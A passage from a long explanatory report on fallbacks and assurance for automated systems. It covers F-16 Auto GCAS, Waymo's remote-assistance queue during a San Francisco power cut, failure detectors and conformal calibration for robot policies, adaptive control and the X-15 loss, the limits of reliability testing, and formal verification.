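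The height an aircraft needs to pull out of a dive can be calculated much like the stopping distance in the braking example. An aircraft flying at 250 m/s in a 30-degree dive loses about 210 metres in a 5-G pull-up, if it is already upright and responds at once. Each second it spends rolling upright first adds 125 metres. A 3-G pull-up would take twice the height of the 5-G one, because gravity offsets one G in either case, leaving 2 G instead of 4 to curve the flight path upward.

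Acting earlier could make the system safer in theory, but it could also interrupt fighter pilots who are flying close to the ground on purpose. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had six earlier systems that only warned the pilot. They often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the systems could not help an unconscious pilot. An engineer on the programme told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

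The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system waits until only a hard manoeuvre will save the aircraft, by which time a pilot who was in control would normally have acted. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended partly on the absence of nuisance activations and on whether the automatic climb resembled what a pilot would do. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, a test project in 2010 included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Engineers later adjusted the path predictions and height margins to protect more of the flight while reducing nuisance activations.

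Published counts of lives saved have risen. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives ten aircraft and 11 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. One of the rescued pilots was a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under high G, according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

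These counts come from organisations that developed or use the system, and nobody can be certain what would have happened without it. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 that did not have Auto GCAS. The aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet (about 6,100 to 1,800 metres) before calls from another pilot woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). If the system had recovered the aircraft in such a case, it would have looked like a save even though the pilot might have woken anyway. Still, an unconscious pilot close to the ground is unlikely to survive without the system, and a dozen such cases are strong evidence that it works on real flights.

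The evidence for its overall effect is weaker. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, and attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to such crashes. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent about 73% of all F-16 deaths. But the 98% figure describes what the system can do, and a comparison of crash rates per flight hour before and after 2014 would be better evidence of what it has achieved.

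Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system cannot act if the mission computer that supplies its data fails. He was warning people not to blame the crash too quickly on the absence of Auto GCAS. If the aircraft's recorded position is wrong, the system would compare its path with the wrong terrain. Navigation can also fail completely. *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024) describes an F-16 lost in 2023 after its navigation unit and the backup both failed in bad weather.

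Some aircraft cannot use Auto GCAS without major changes. It needs digital flight controls, and Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue ones. In October 2026, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* that new flight-control software, released in July, was still in testing.

### When every vehicle asks for help at once

People can check a driverless taxi's decisions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, programs its cars to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a person to confirm that its choice is safe. This works well as long as few cars need an answer at once.

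On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that requests for confirmation rose sharply and a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

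Such a queue can grow suddenly. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send ten requests a minute and hardly wait. During a power cut they send 60, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then waits 15 minutes.

The weakness is the same as in the 27 programs. On an ordinary day, requests for help are roughly independent, so a small team can serve a large fleet, but a power cut makes the requests all arrive together. Bainbridge's warning that automation leaves people with the hardest work applies here, because the assistants face the most requests when the streets are least familiar.

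Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they worked in smaller power cuts. It is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check. A car that knows about the power cut may still meet a police officer directing traffic by hand, as officers did at many junctions that Saturday. The company's account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders cannot judge how much spare capacity Waymo needed.

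### When stopping is a hazard

Stopping under uncertainty is usually cautious for one car on a quiet street. The risk depends on where the car stops, how long it has to stay there and how many other cars do the same.

Suppose a car that crosses a dark junction without help has a one in 100,000 chance of crashing, and that a person's confirmation would remove this risk. Suppose also that each minute it stands in the traffic lane carries a one in a million chance of a crash. With these invented figures, waiting is 20 times safer than crossing if an answer comes in 30 seconds. After ten minutes the risks are equal, so a car at the back of the 15-minute queue would have been safer crossing at once. The calculation leaves out harm to other people, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind the stopped cars.

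A fixed rule to stop and ask for help will therefore be wrong in some situations. A better fallback would account for the expected wait and keep a suitable stopping place within reach, just as Simplex keeps the plant within its recovery region. A car could stay out of a junction unless it had room to leave, or pull into a side street before asking for help.

Some machines cannot stop safely when a problem occurs. An aircraft has to keep flying, so Auto GCAS makes it climb and then returns control to the pilot. The climb can be dangerous if another aircraft is above. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a second automatic system, for avoiding mid-air collisions, which the developers have combined with Auto GCAS. The combined system has to find a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the other aircraft.

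For fleets on the road, the hardest cases are emergencies in which stopped vehicles block people trying to help. After the power cut, the safety researchers Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings argued that robotaxi companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can cope with large-scale failures. funkyweird's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), a blog post quoting a Reuters report, includes Koopman's warning that the same behaviour would have been a real problem in an earthquake. An earthquake could also damage the phone network that carries the cars' requests, and then more assistants would not help.

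## Can a controller recognise unfamiliar conditions and adapt?

A driverless taxi can ask for help at a dark traffic light because its designers wrote a rule for that situation, but designers cannot write rules for conditions that nobody foresaw. Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, a summary of a research grant to Percy Liang at Stanford University, notes that most systems cannot detect when their underlying assumptions have failed. Engineers can add a detector that estimates how unfamiliar the conditions are or how likely the controller is to fail. They can also use an adaptive controller, which changes its own settings while it runs.

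### Scoring unfamiliarity

A detector calculates a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A simple score measures how far the controller's inputs are from those in its training data, allowing for inputs that normally change together. Suppose a drone's motor power and upward acceleration have a correlation of 0.9. Let x and y be their distances from their averages, in standard deviations. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

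d² = (x² − 2 × 0.9xy + y²)/(1 − 0.9²)

If power and acceleration are both two standard deviations above average, d² is about 4. If power is two standard deviations above average and acceleration is two below, d² is 80. Neither reading is unusual alone, but high power with low acceleration suggests a damaged propeller or an unexpected load.

Camera images contain too many numbers for such a simple formula. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use a pair of neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on data from successful runs. The second network was not trained on unfamiliar images, so on these the two outputs diverge.

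A detector can also monitor the activity inside the controller's network, as the watchdog on the learned attitude controller flown in orbit did. *SAFE* (2025) applies this idea to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A small second network learns from successful and failed runs to estimate the likelihood of failure. In one simulated test, the activity during failures on different tasks fell in the same region, so a detector trained on some tasks might work on others. The pattern was much less clear on a physical arm with more varied tasks.

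Disagreement between predictions is another warning sign. Designers can train several models and compare their outputs, but running them all takes computing time. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead compares successive plans from a single model. Many robot controllers plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep sending the arm to different places, the robot is probably in trouble. An occasional change of plan is normal, so the detector averages the differences over time.

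Calculating prediction error requires a model of the system being controlled. If a drone should accelerate at 2 m/s² after a command but its sensors report 1 m/s², the score is the difference, 1 m/s². The lander's altitude filter calculated a similar difference. As in that example, a controller cannot tell from a large difference alone whether the model or the sensor is wrong. Seligmann and colleagues add that predicting future camera images takes a lot of computation and gives noisy scores.

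### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to wipe up spills with white and grey towels, then gave it a green one. The robot usually failed but sometimes succeeded, so an alarm for every new towel colour would have interrupted the successful attempts. Detectors can also miss failures. Seligmann and colleagues warn that theirs can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instructions, because its movements and internal activity look normal.

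Römer and colleagues try to distinguish harmless novelty from coming failure by combining two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the images are, and the other samples many possible plans from the controller and measures how scattered they are. Plans that form two distinct groups, passing an obstacle on the left or right, are no cause for concern, but plans scattered in all directions suggest that the controller has no clear course of action. The table shows averages over three simulated and two physical tasks.

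| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | Successes falsely flagged | Average alarm time, as share of time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high, threshold with a statistical guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The last rule is fast and misses nothing because it flags almost every run. Requiring both scores to be high makes the detector usable, although the sensitive version still interrupts about a third of the successful runs.

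### How a small error rate produces many alarms

A detector that makes one decision a second makes 3,600 an hour. If each decision on a healthy machine has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the average is

0.01 × 3,600 = 36 false alarms an hour

To average one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the detector could make only one in 3.6 million decisions. Requiring three alarms in a row before responding reduces false responses. If the errors were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 280 hours. But glare on a camera can affect every decision for ten seconds, so the real improvement is smaller. Waiting for the third alarm also delays the response to a real failure by two seconds.

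The value of an alarm depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of its runs, and a detector catches 90% of failures and falsely flags 5% of successes. In 10,000 runs, the detector catches 90 failures and raises 495 false alarms, so 15% of its alarms are real. If half of the runs failed, 95% of the alarms would be real. Failures are often about that common in laboratory tests. The physical test in *SAFE*, for example, used 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task.

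In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower limit for the share of alarms that are real. This limit ranged from 58 to 71% in their simulated tests, but it would be much lower for a robot that seldom fails.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration uses a set of successful runs to choose a threshold with a known limit on false alarms. In its simplest form, engineers record the highest score in each run and sort the results. If they have 99 runs and will accept false alarms in 5% of successful runs, they set the threshold at the 95th lowest score. When a new successful run is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

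This argument doesn't assume a normal distribution or require knowing how the detector works. The 5% limit applies to the whole run, however many decisions the detector makes. But if each run lasts a minute, a 5% chance of a false alarm per run still allows an average of three false alarms an hour.

The guarantee depends on the number of calibration runs. With ten runs, a threshold chosen this way cannot guarantee a rate below one in 11, or about 9%. Römer and colleagues calibrated each physical task with ten successful runs and averaged their results over limits from 1 to 10%, but the ranking argument could support only the loosest of those limits.

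The more basic requirement is that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs would not change their joint probability. Novel conditions break this requirement. If fog raises every score, almost every foggy run may exceed the threshold even if the controller copes well. The standard guarantee also does not limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

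When *SAFE* calibrated its detector on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit in three of five benchmarks. In Xu and colleagues' tests on physical robots, a detector with thresholds set in familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run in a new setting. Engineers can correct the thresholds with successful runs from the new setting, but they cannot collect those runs for a condition they have not foreseen.

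They can, however, deliberately vary the calibration conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the runs used for training and calibration. Their detector then did better at spotting failures on a physical robot arm that faced new tasks, objects and lighting. With one of the two robot models, its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With the other model, the improved detector scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

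Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on false alarms and missed failures together. Their method gives no threshold if the calibration data cannot support both limits, which happened in four to seven of 14 simulated trials, depending on the limits. In the remaining trials, both limits held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of those trials, compared with at most 21% of trials for two standard conformal methods. The comparison may favour the new method, since the trials without a threshold could have been the harder ones. But withholding a threshold is still useful, because engineers learn before deployment that the detector is not good enough for the job.

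### Results on physical robots

Recent studies on physical robots mostly use tabletop and household tasks. They measure success differently, so the results in the table are not directly comparable.

| Study | Physical tasks | Unfamiliar conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | 13 tasks with one arm | Three tasks kept out of training | ROC-AUC of 86.8 on familiar tasks, 64.2 on new ones |
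| Xu and colleagues | Folding a towel, wiping up a spill | Crumpled or green towel, stray spatula | Best balanced accuracy averaged about 74% |
| Römer and colleagues | Folding a rope, pushing a chair | New starting positions | Balanced accuracy of 85% and 96% |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Eight tasks | One task kept out of training | Early-detection score of 47.6 on familiar tasks, 25.8 on new ones |

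ROC-AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Guessing gives 50 on both measures. The early-detection score counts only alarms raised by the time the failure begins, and guessing gives about 20.

The drop on new tasks is the most important result for unanticipated situations. An ROC-AUC of 64.2 means the detector wrongly ranks a success above a failure in more than a third of success-failure pairs. A score of 25.8 is only slightly better than guessing, and an older detector scored 25.1 in the same test. Römer and colleagues report much better figures, but they changed the starting conditions of a known task, which is less novel than a new task. The 74% in Xu and colleagues' study is an average of the best results among several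 scoring methods, so an engineer who had to choose one method in advance would probably do worse.

Detection performance also depends on the controller. Seligmann and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models on six physical tasks, with about 80 runs for each combination. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The area ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for one model and from 0.63 to 0.96 for the other.

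An alarm must also come early enough to be useful. In Römer and colleagues' physical tests, the alarm came, on average, after 33% of the time limit in the rope test and 27% in the chair test. Seligmann and colleagues' detector added only one to three milliseconds to planning steps of 77 and 136 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues found that an older method, which compares 256 sampled plans at each step, took 1.45 seconds per step and often raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished.

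*FailureSpot* (2026) reports alarms before the average start of failure, after training with labels on only 15% of the time steps. An early average can still include late alarms. The start of a failure is also partly a matter of judgement, since a robot that misses an object may grasp it on the next attempt. Podolinsky and colleagues used a language model to label the failure times from video, so errors in those labels could affect their results.

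### Controllers that adapt

An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters from the difference between how the plant behaves and how it should behave. Let x be an aircraft's roll rate, u the control command and θ an unknown number that describes how the aircraft responds to its own rolling:

dx/dt = θx + u

The designers want the roll rate to follow a reference xₘ:

dxₘ/dt = −m·xₘ + m·r

where r is the target and m sets how quickly the aircraft should reach it. If they knew θ, the command u = −(m + θ)x + m·r would produce exactly this behaviour. The controller uses an estimate θ̂ in place of θ and updates it from the tracking error e = x − xₘ:

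dθ̂/dt = γ·e·x

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the aircraft rolls faster than it should, the estimate rises and the controller pushes back harder.

To show that this process is stable, engineers combine the tracking error and the error in the estimate:

V = e²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

Under the update rule, dV/dt = −m·e², so V never increases. The tracking error therefore stays bounded, and for a bounded target it eventually disappears. The estimate of θ may never become correct, for example because an aircraft that never rolls gives the controller no information about θ.

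The proof covers any constant θ, but it assumes that the unknown effect has the form θx, that the sensor is accurate, and that the command acts immediately with a known strength and direction. More elaborate designs allow for bounded disturbances and slow changes in θ. The proof would not hold if the controls were reversed. If thrusters pushed the wrong way, as Hitomi's could, each update would make the controller push harder in the wrong direction.

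The method works well for slow changes. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) attributes much of the need for adaptive control to ageing, drift and other changes that require new control settings. After a sudden change, V jumps to a higher value and the error may be large until the controller adapts. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes large early errors in a flight test in which engineers used the flaps to remove an aircraft's natural stability in roll. The errors shrank as the software learned a more accurate model. The pilot had climbed to the test altitude before engaging the system, so there was room for the early errors.

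### Limits on the controls, and the X-15

If a control surface is already moving as far or as fast as it can, the aircraft falls behind its reference even when the controller's parameter estimate is correct. An ordinary update rule then changes the estimate as if it were wrong. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) simulated an aircraft flying at about 150 m/s and found that an adaptive controller became unstable if its update rule ignored these limits. The paper's remedy is to correct the update for the part of the command that the actuators could not deliver.

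An adaptive controller contributed to the loss of an X-15, an American rocket plane, on 15 November 1967. The controller adjusted its gain, which determines how far the controls move in response to an error. A high gain suits thin air, where the control surfaces have little effect, but in denser air it can make the aircraft respond too strongly.

During the climb, an electrical disturbance degraded the X-15's control system. The aircraft turned away from its flight path, and its pilot, Michael Adams, may have misread an instrument and become disoriented. The aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin, but the adaptive system then went into a pitching oscillation that prevented it from lowering the gain as the air grew denser. The oscillation became more violent until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams. The electrical fault and the loss of heading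 had already contributed to the accident, but the aircraft might still have recovered when the adaptive system failed to lower the gain.

### Learned adaptation to wind

A neural network can describe effects that are too complicated for a term such as θx, but retraining a whole network in flight would be slow and hard to analyse. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) divides the task. Before the flight, a network learns a set of patterns that describe how air pushes on a drone in different winds. In flight, the controller changes only the weight of each pattern:

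estimated wind force = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

The patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on are fixed functions of the drone's motion, while the weights a₁, a₂ and so on change with the wind. Because the weights enter the equation linearly, engineers can analyse the updates much as they do in conventional adaptive control, and the paper claims a stability guarantee.

The network needed only 12 minutes of flight data. In a wind tunnel with winds of up to 12.1 m/s (43.6 km/h), the drone followed its path with substantially smaller errors than it did with conventional nonlinear and adaptive controllers. This is strong evidence that the controller can adapt to wind, but a new fault may produce a force that no combination of the learned patterns can describe. A broken propeller, for instance, also reduces the force available to compensate.

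### Adapting, falling back or asking for help

When the cause is unknown, the choice depends on how much time remains and what still works. Suppose a drone's deviation from its path doubles every half second and is now a tenth of the largest deviation from which it can recover. It will reach that limit in

0.5 × log₂(10) ≈ 1.7 seconds

If a fallback takes half a second to act, the controller must trigger it within about 1.2 seconds. It can try to adapt during that time, but a detector that waits two seconds for confirmation is too slow, and so is a person who takes 30 seconds to answer.

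Adaptation keeps the task going, and may not need a diagnosis, if the change resembles one in the model and the controls still have enough force. It cannot replace a dead actuator, so the controller then has to switch to other hardware, as Remote Agent did with its thrusters. Adaptation can also hide a worsening fault by compensating for it, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general, so engineers can monitor the adapted parameters. If a drone needs twice its usual control force in calm air, something has probably broken, even if the drone is still on course.

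A trusted backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, can handle more causes of failure if it does not have the same fault as the main controller. Asking for help adds knowledge that the controller lacks. This works best once the fallback has made the plant safe, as when a spacecraft enters safe mode and waits for instructions from the ground.

When a fault is unknown, it is therefore reasonable for the controller to adapt only while the fallback can still recover the plant, switch to the fallback if the error does not shrink in time, and ask for help once the plant is stable. A lander in powered descent may have no safe state to switch to, so it may have to keep adapting or change to another landing method.

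Podolinsky and colleagues propose a more selective approach, in which the detector predicts the three most likely kinds of failure and the robot stops, retries or hands over to a person according to the riskiest of them. In one demonstration, the detector raised an alarm when a robot arm was about to miss a toy mushroom. The system paused, moved the gripper towards the mushroom and let the original controller finish the task. They did not measure how often such corrections work. On new physical tasks, the detector's single best guess at the kind of failure was only 8% more accurate than always naming the most common one. When a wrong guess could cause damage, that advantage is too small to justify retrying, and a robot arm should stop if it can do so safely.

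## How much can be tested or proved before deployment?

The failure detectors in recent robot studies did much worse on new tasks than on familiar ones, and researchers discovered this only because they had kept some tasks back for testing. Engineers about to launch a spacecraft likewise need to know how its whole control system will handle new situations. They can run the system many times and count the failures, search for failures deliberately, or prove that certain failures cannot happen. Each method gives evidence about certain conditions, which may not include an unanticipated situation.

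### What a clean test record shows

Let p be the chance that a system fails on one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

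If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% (3 divided by 3,000) on its failure rate per run. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a certain complication.

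The bound applies only if the tests are a random sample of the conditions in which the system will operate. Remote Agent completed roughly 3,000 ground runs without a deadlock, which would have put the risk below 0.1% per run. It then deadlocked on its first run in space, probably because the timing was different there.

Suppose that 1% of a lander's descents encounter a kind of wind that the simulator does not include, and that the controller always crashes the lander in that wind. The true failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the 0.1% bound from 3,000 simulated runs without a failure. Another 27,000 failure-free runs on the same simulator would lower the bound to 0.01%, but the true failure rate would still be at least 1%.

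A condition that occurs once in 1,000 descents will appear in only about three of 3,000 random tests. Three tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% in that condition. Engineers can run extra tests of it and then weight the results by how often it occurs in service, but only if someone has thought of the condition.

### Why testing cannot reach the highest standards

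Some systems have to be so reliable that demonstrating it would take too long, even with perfectly representative tests. According to Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, life-critical systems are typically required to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. One failure in a billion ten-hour missions means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing several copies at once reduces the time needed, but not by enough to make such testing practical.

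| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Even if a program keeps improving at a steady rate as engineers repair it, finding enough bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement can take far too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six successive repairs. If the trend continued, a flight controller that processes ten inputs a second would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

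Testing can be feasible for a system that acts seldom and can be tested quickly. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli don't think this helps much, because real-time controllers usually have much faster cycles. Testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

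Their argument is about extreme reliability and doesn't rule out quantifying lower levels. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard in such a case may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

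Testing can demonstrate the reliability that most planetary landers need. A mission that accepts a 1% chance of losing the lander to a software failure needs only 300 simulated descents without a failure, which a fast simulator could finish in a day. Choosing which 300 descents to simulate is harder. The simulations for HAKUTO-R's first landing left out the crater rim that led to the crash, so more runs over the same simulated terrain would not have revealed the problem.

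### Searching for failures

Random tests spend most of their time on ordinary conditions. In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses the disturbances in a simulation and learns from each run which choices bring the system closer to failure. It tries to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

maximise ln P(d₁) + ln P(d₂) + … + ln P(d_T)

where d₁ to d_T are the disturbances at each step and only sequences that cause a failure count. Without the probabilities, the search would find useless answers, such as a lander that crashes in a wind that never blows.

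For example, a lander might crash only if a strong gust hits it in each of the last five seconds of its descent. If each gust has a 5% chance, the combination occurs about once in 3.2 million descents, and 3,000 random runs have about a 0.1% chance of including it. A search program can detect that two gusts in a row leave the lander less stable than one, then try a third.

This makes adaptive stress testing good at exposing unlucky combinations of familiar disturbances, but it does not measure how often the system fails. The rule of three does not apply because the search does not draw its runs at random, and a search that finds no failure may have missed the cases where the system fails. The method is also limited to disturbances that someone has put into the simulator.

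### What a proof covers

A proof can cover cases that nobody has run. It connects a property, such as "the robot stops if there is an obstacle", with a model of the system and a set of assumptions about everything outside the model:

if the model is accurate and the assumptions hold, the property holds

Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* gives a very small example of a robot with two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow a path if it believes there is one. Each belief can be present or absent, so a model checker can examine all four cases. If the path rule has priority, the robot drives on towards the obstacle when it believes there is both an obstacle and a path. Dennis reports that model checking typically finds errors of this kind, where the designers did not correctly specify what to do when several things happen at once.

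Exhaustive checking suits such combinations because a computer can list them all. It offers much less protection against a condition that is missing from the model. If the robot has no belief about ice, none of the four cases includes a slippery path.

### Correct decisions from false beliefs

Modelling the outside world accurately enough for a proof is usually impossible. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in an article also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, propose to leave most of the world out of the proof. They would verify that the software makes the right choice given its beliefs, whatever the consequences turn out to be. A central property has this form:

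always (the agent believes an option is unsafe → the agent does not choose it)

An agent here is a program that makes the system's high-level decisions. Its beliefs are stored statements, such as "fuel low" or "path clear", which may be false. It also has goals and a set of plans for achieving them. Ordinary control loops handle continuous work, such as holding a course, and engineers can analyse these loops mathematically and test them in simulation.

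The division makes exhaustive checking practical. A fuel gauge can give an enormous number of readings, but the agent's decisions usually depend only on whether the fuel has fallen below a threshold. The checker supplies every combination of these yes-or-no beliefs and explores what the agent does in each case. It runs the agent's actual program, using a later version of the Java PathFinder software from the Remote Agent work, so engineers don't have to write a simplified model of it.

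Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that people judge one another in a similar way, considering a person to have behaved safely if they considered the available information and competently made the safest choice. The method can therefore distinguish an agent that knowingly chose a dangerous option from one that had wrong information. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) adds that this helps determine whether an agent would make the same decisions as a human operator with the same sensor readings. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* also considers the approach practical for robots, because their designers have at best partial knowledge of the environment.

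This approach checks whether a system's decisions are right given its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. Schiaparelli's software calculated that the lander was below the surface of Mars, and its rule for stopping the thrusters gave the correct answer for that altitude, so the check would have found nothing wrong. HAKUTO-R's first lander likewise slowed down correctly for a landing, but it was still 5 km above the surface. Because a mission needs its lander to survive, engineers also have to find out whether the lander's beliefs are likely to be true.

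The same gap appears when engineers combine proofs about several parts of a system. Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover that must drive to a charger when its battery runs low. One program has to report that the battery is low, another has to make the charger the next destination, and a route planner has to include that destination in every route it suggests. Engineers can prove each step with a different tool and join the results. But if the battery monitor wrongly reports a full charge, the rover is not sent to the charger and can run out of power without violating any of the three proved properties.

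### Checking the assumptions during operation

Engineers can monitor some of the assumptions behind a proof while the system runs. In Dennis's example, a cruise control agent receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at its speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. These facts can combine in 16 ways at every step. If engineers assume that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, 10 combinations remain.

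| Assumptions about the driver | States explored | Time to prove the property |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Never presses both pedals, accelerates only when safe | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The property was, roughly, that the car would always return to a state it believed safe or be braking. The assumptions cut the proof time by almost three-quarters, but they could also hide a fault. Dennis's team removed the part of the program that stopped the driver from accelerating when it was unsafe. The faulty program still passed the proof with the assumptions, because they ruled out a driver who would accelerate when it was unsafe.

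The team then put the program in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time. A monitor compared each event with the assumptions, detected the violation and gave a warning. The engineers had written the assumptions once, in a form that generated both the monitor and the simplified world for the proof, so the two always had the same assumptions.

This monitor checks whether the proof still applies, whereas runtime assurance checks whether a command would break a safety limit. The monitor can detect that an assumption has failed without identifying the cause. On Schiaparelli, a monitor could have tested the assumption that the gyroscopes' saturation flag would last no longer than 15 milliseconds. It would have given a warning well before the radar came on, even though nobody had predicted how the parachute would swing.

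This only partly solves the problem of false beliefs. Someone has to write the assumption in a form a program can check, and the designers of failed systems have often made the fatal assumption without noticing. A monitor that uses the same faulty sensor as the controller may also detect nothing unusual. Dennis leaves the response to a warning open, suggesting that the system could record it, hand control to a person or enter a fail-safe mode, but a lander may not have time for any of these.

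### Bounding the output of a neural network

A neural network has no readable list of rules and beliefs, so engineers verify it by calculating limits on its output for a whole set of inputs. A tiny invented network shows how. Its inputs x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, and it has two neurons that replace negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x − y)

h₂ = max(0, y − x)

output = h₁ + h₂

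The engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two maximums proves only that the output never exceeds 2. This limit is too loose because it allows for both neurons being positive at once, which can never happen.

The verifier can therefore split the problem into two cases, a method programmers call branch and bound. If x is at least y, h₂ is zero and the output is at most 1. If x is less than y, h₁ is zero and the output is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

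The number of cases can double with every neuron, so a network with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cases. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Practical tools calculate tighter limits so they need to split far fewer neurons.

ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, was an early test of these methods. Its networks are small, with about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and are now a standard test problem. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* uses them as a worked example for customers of the company's commercial software.

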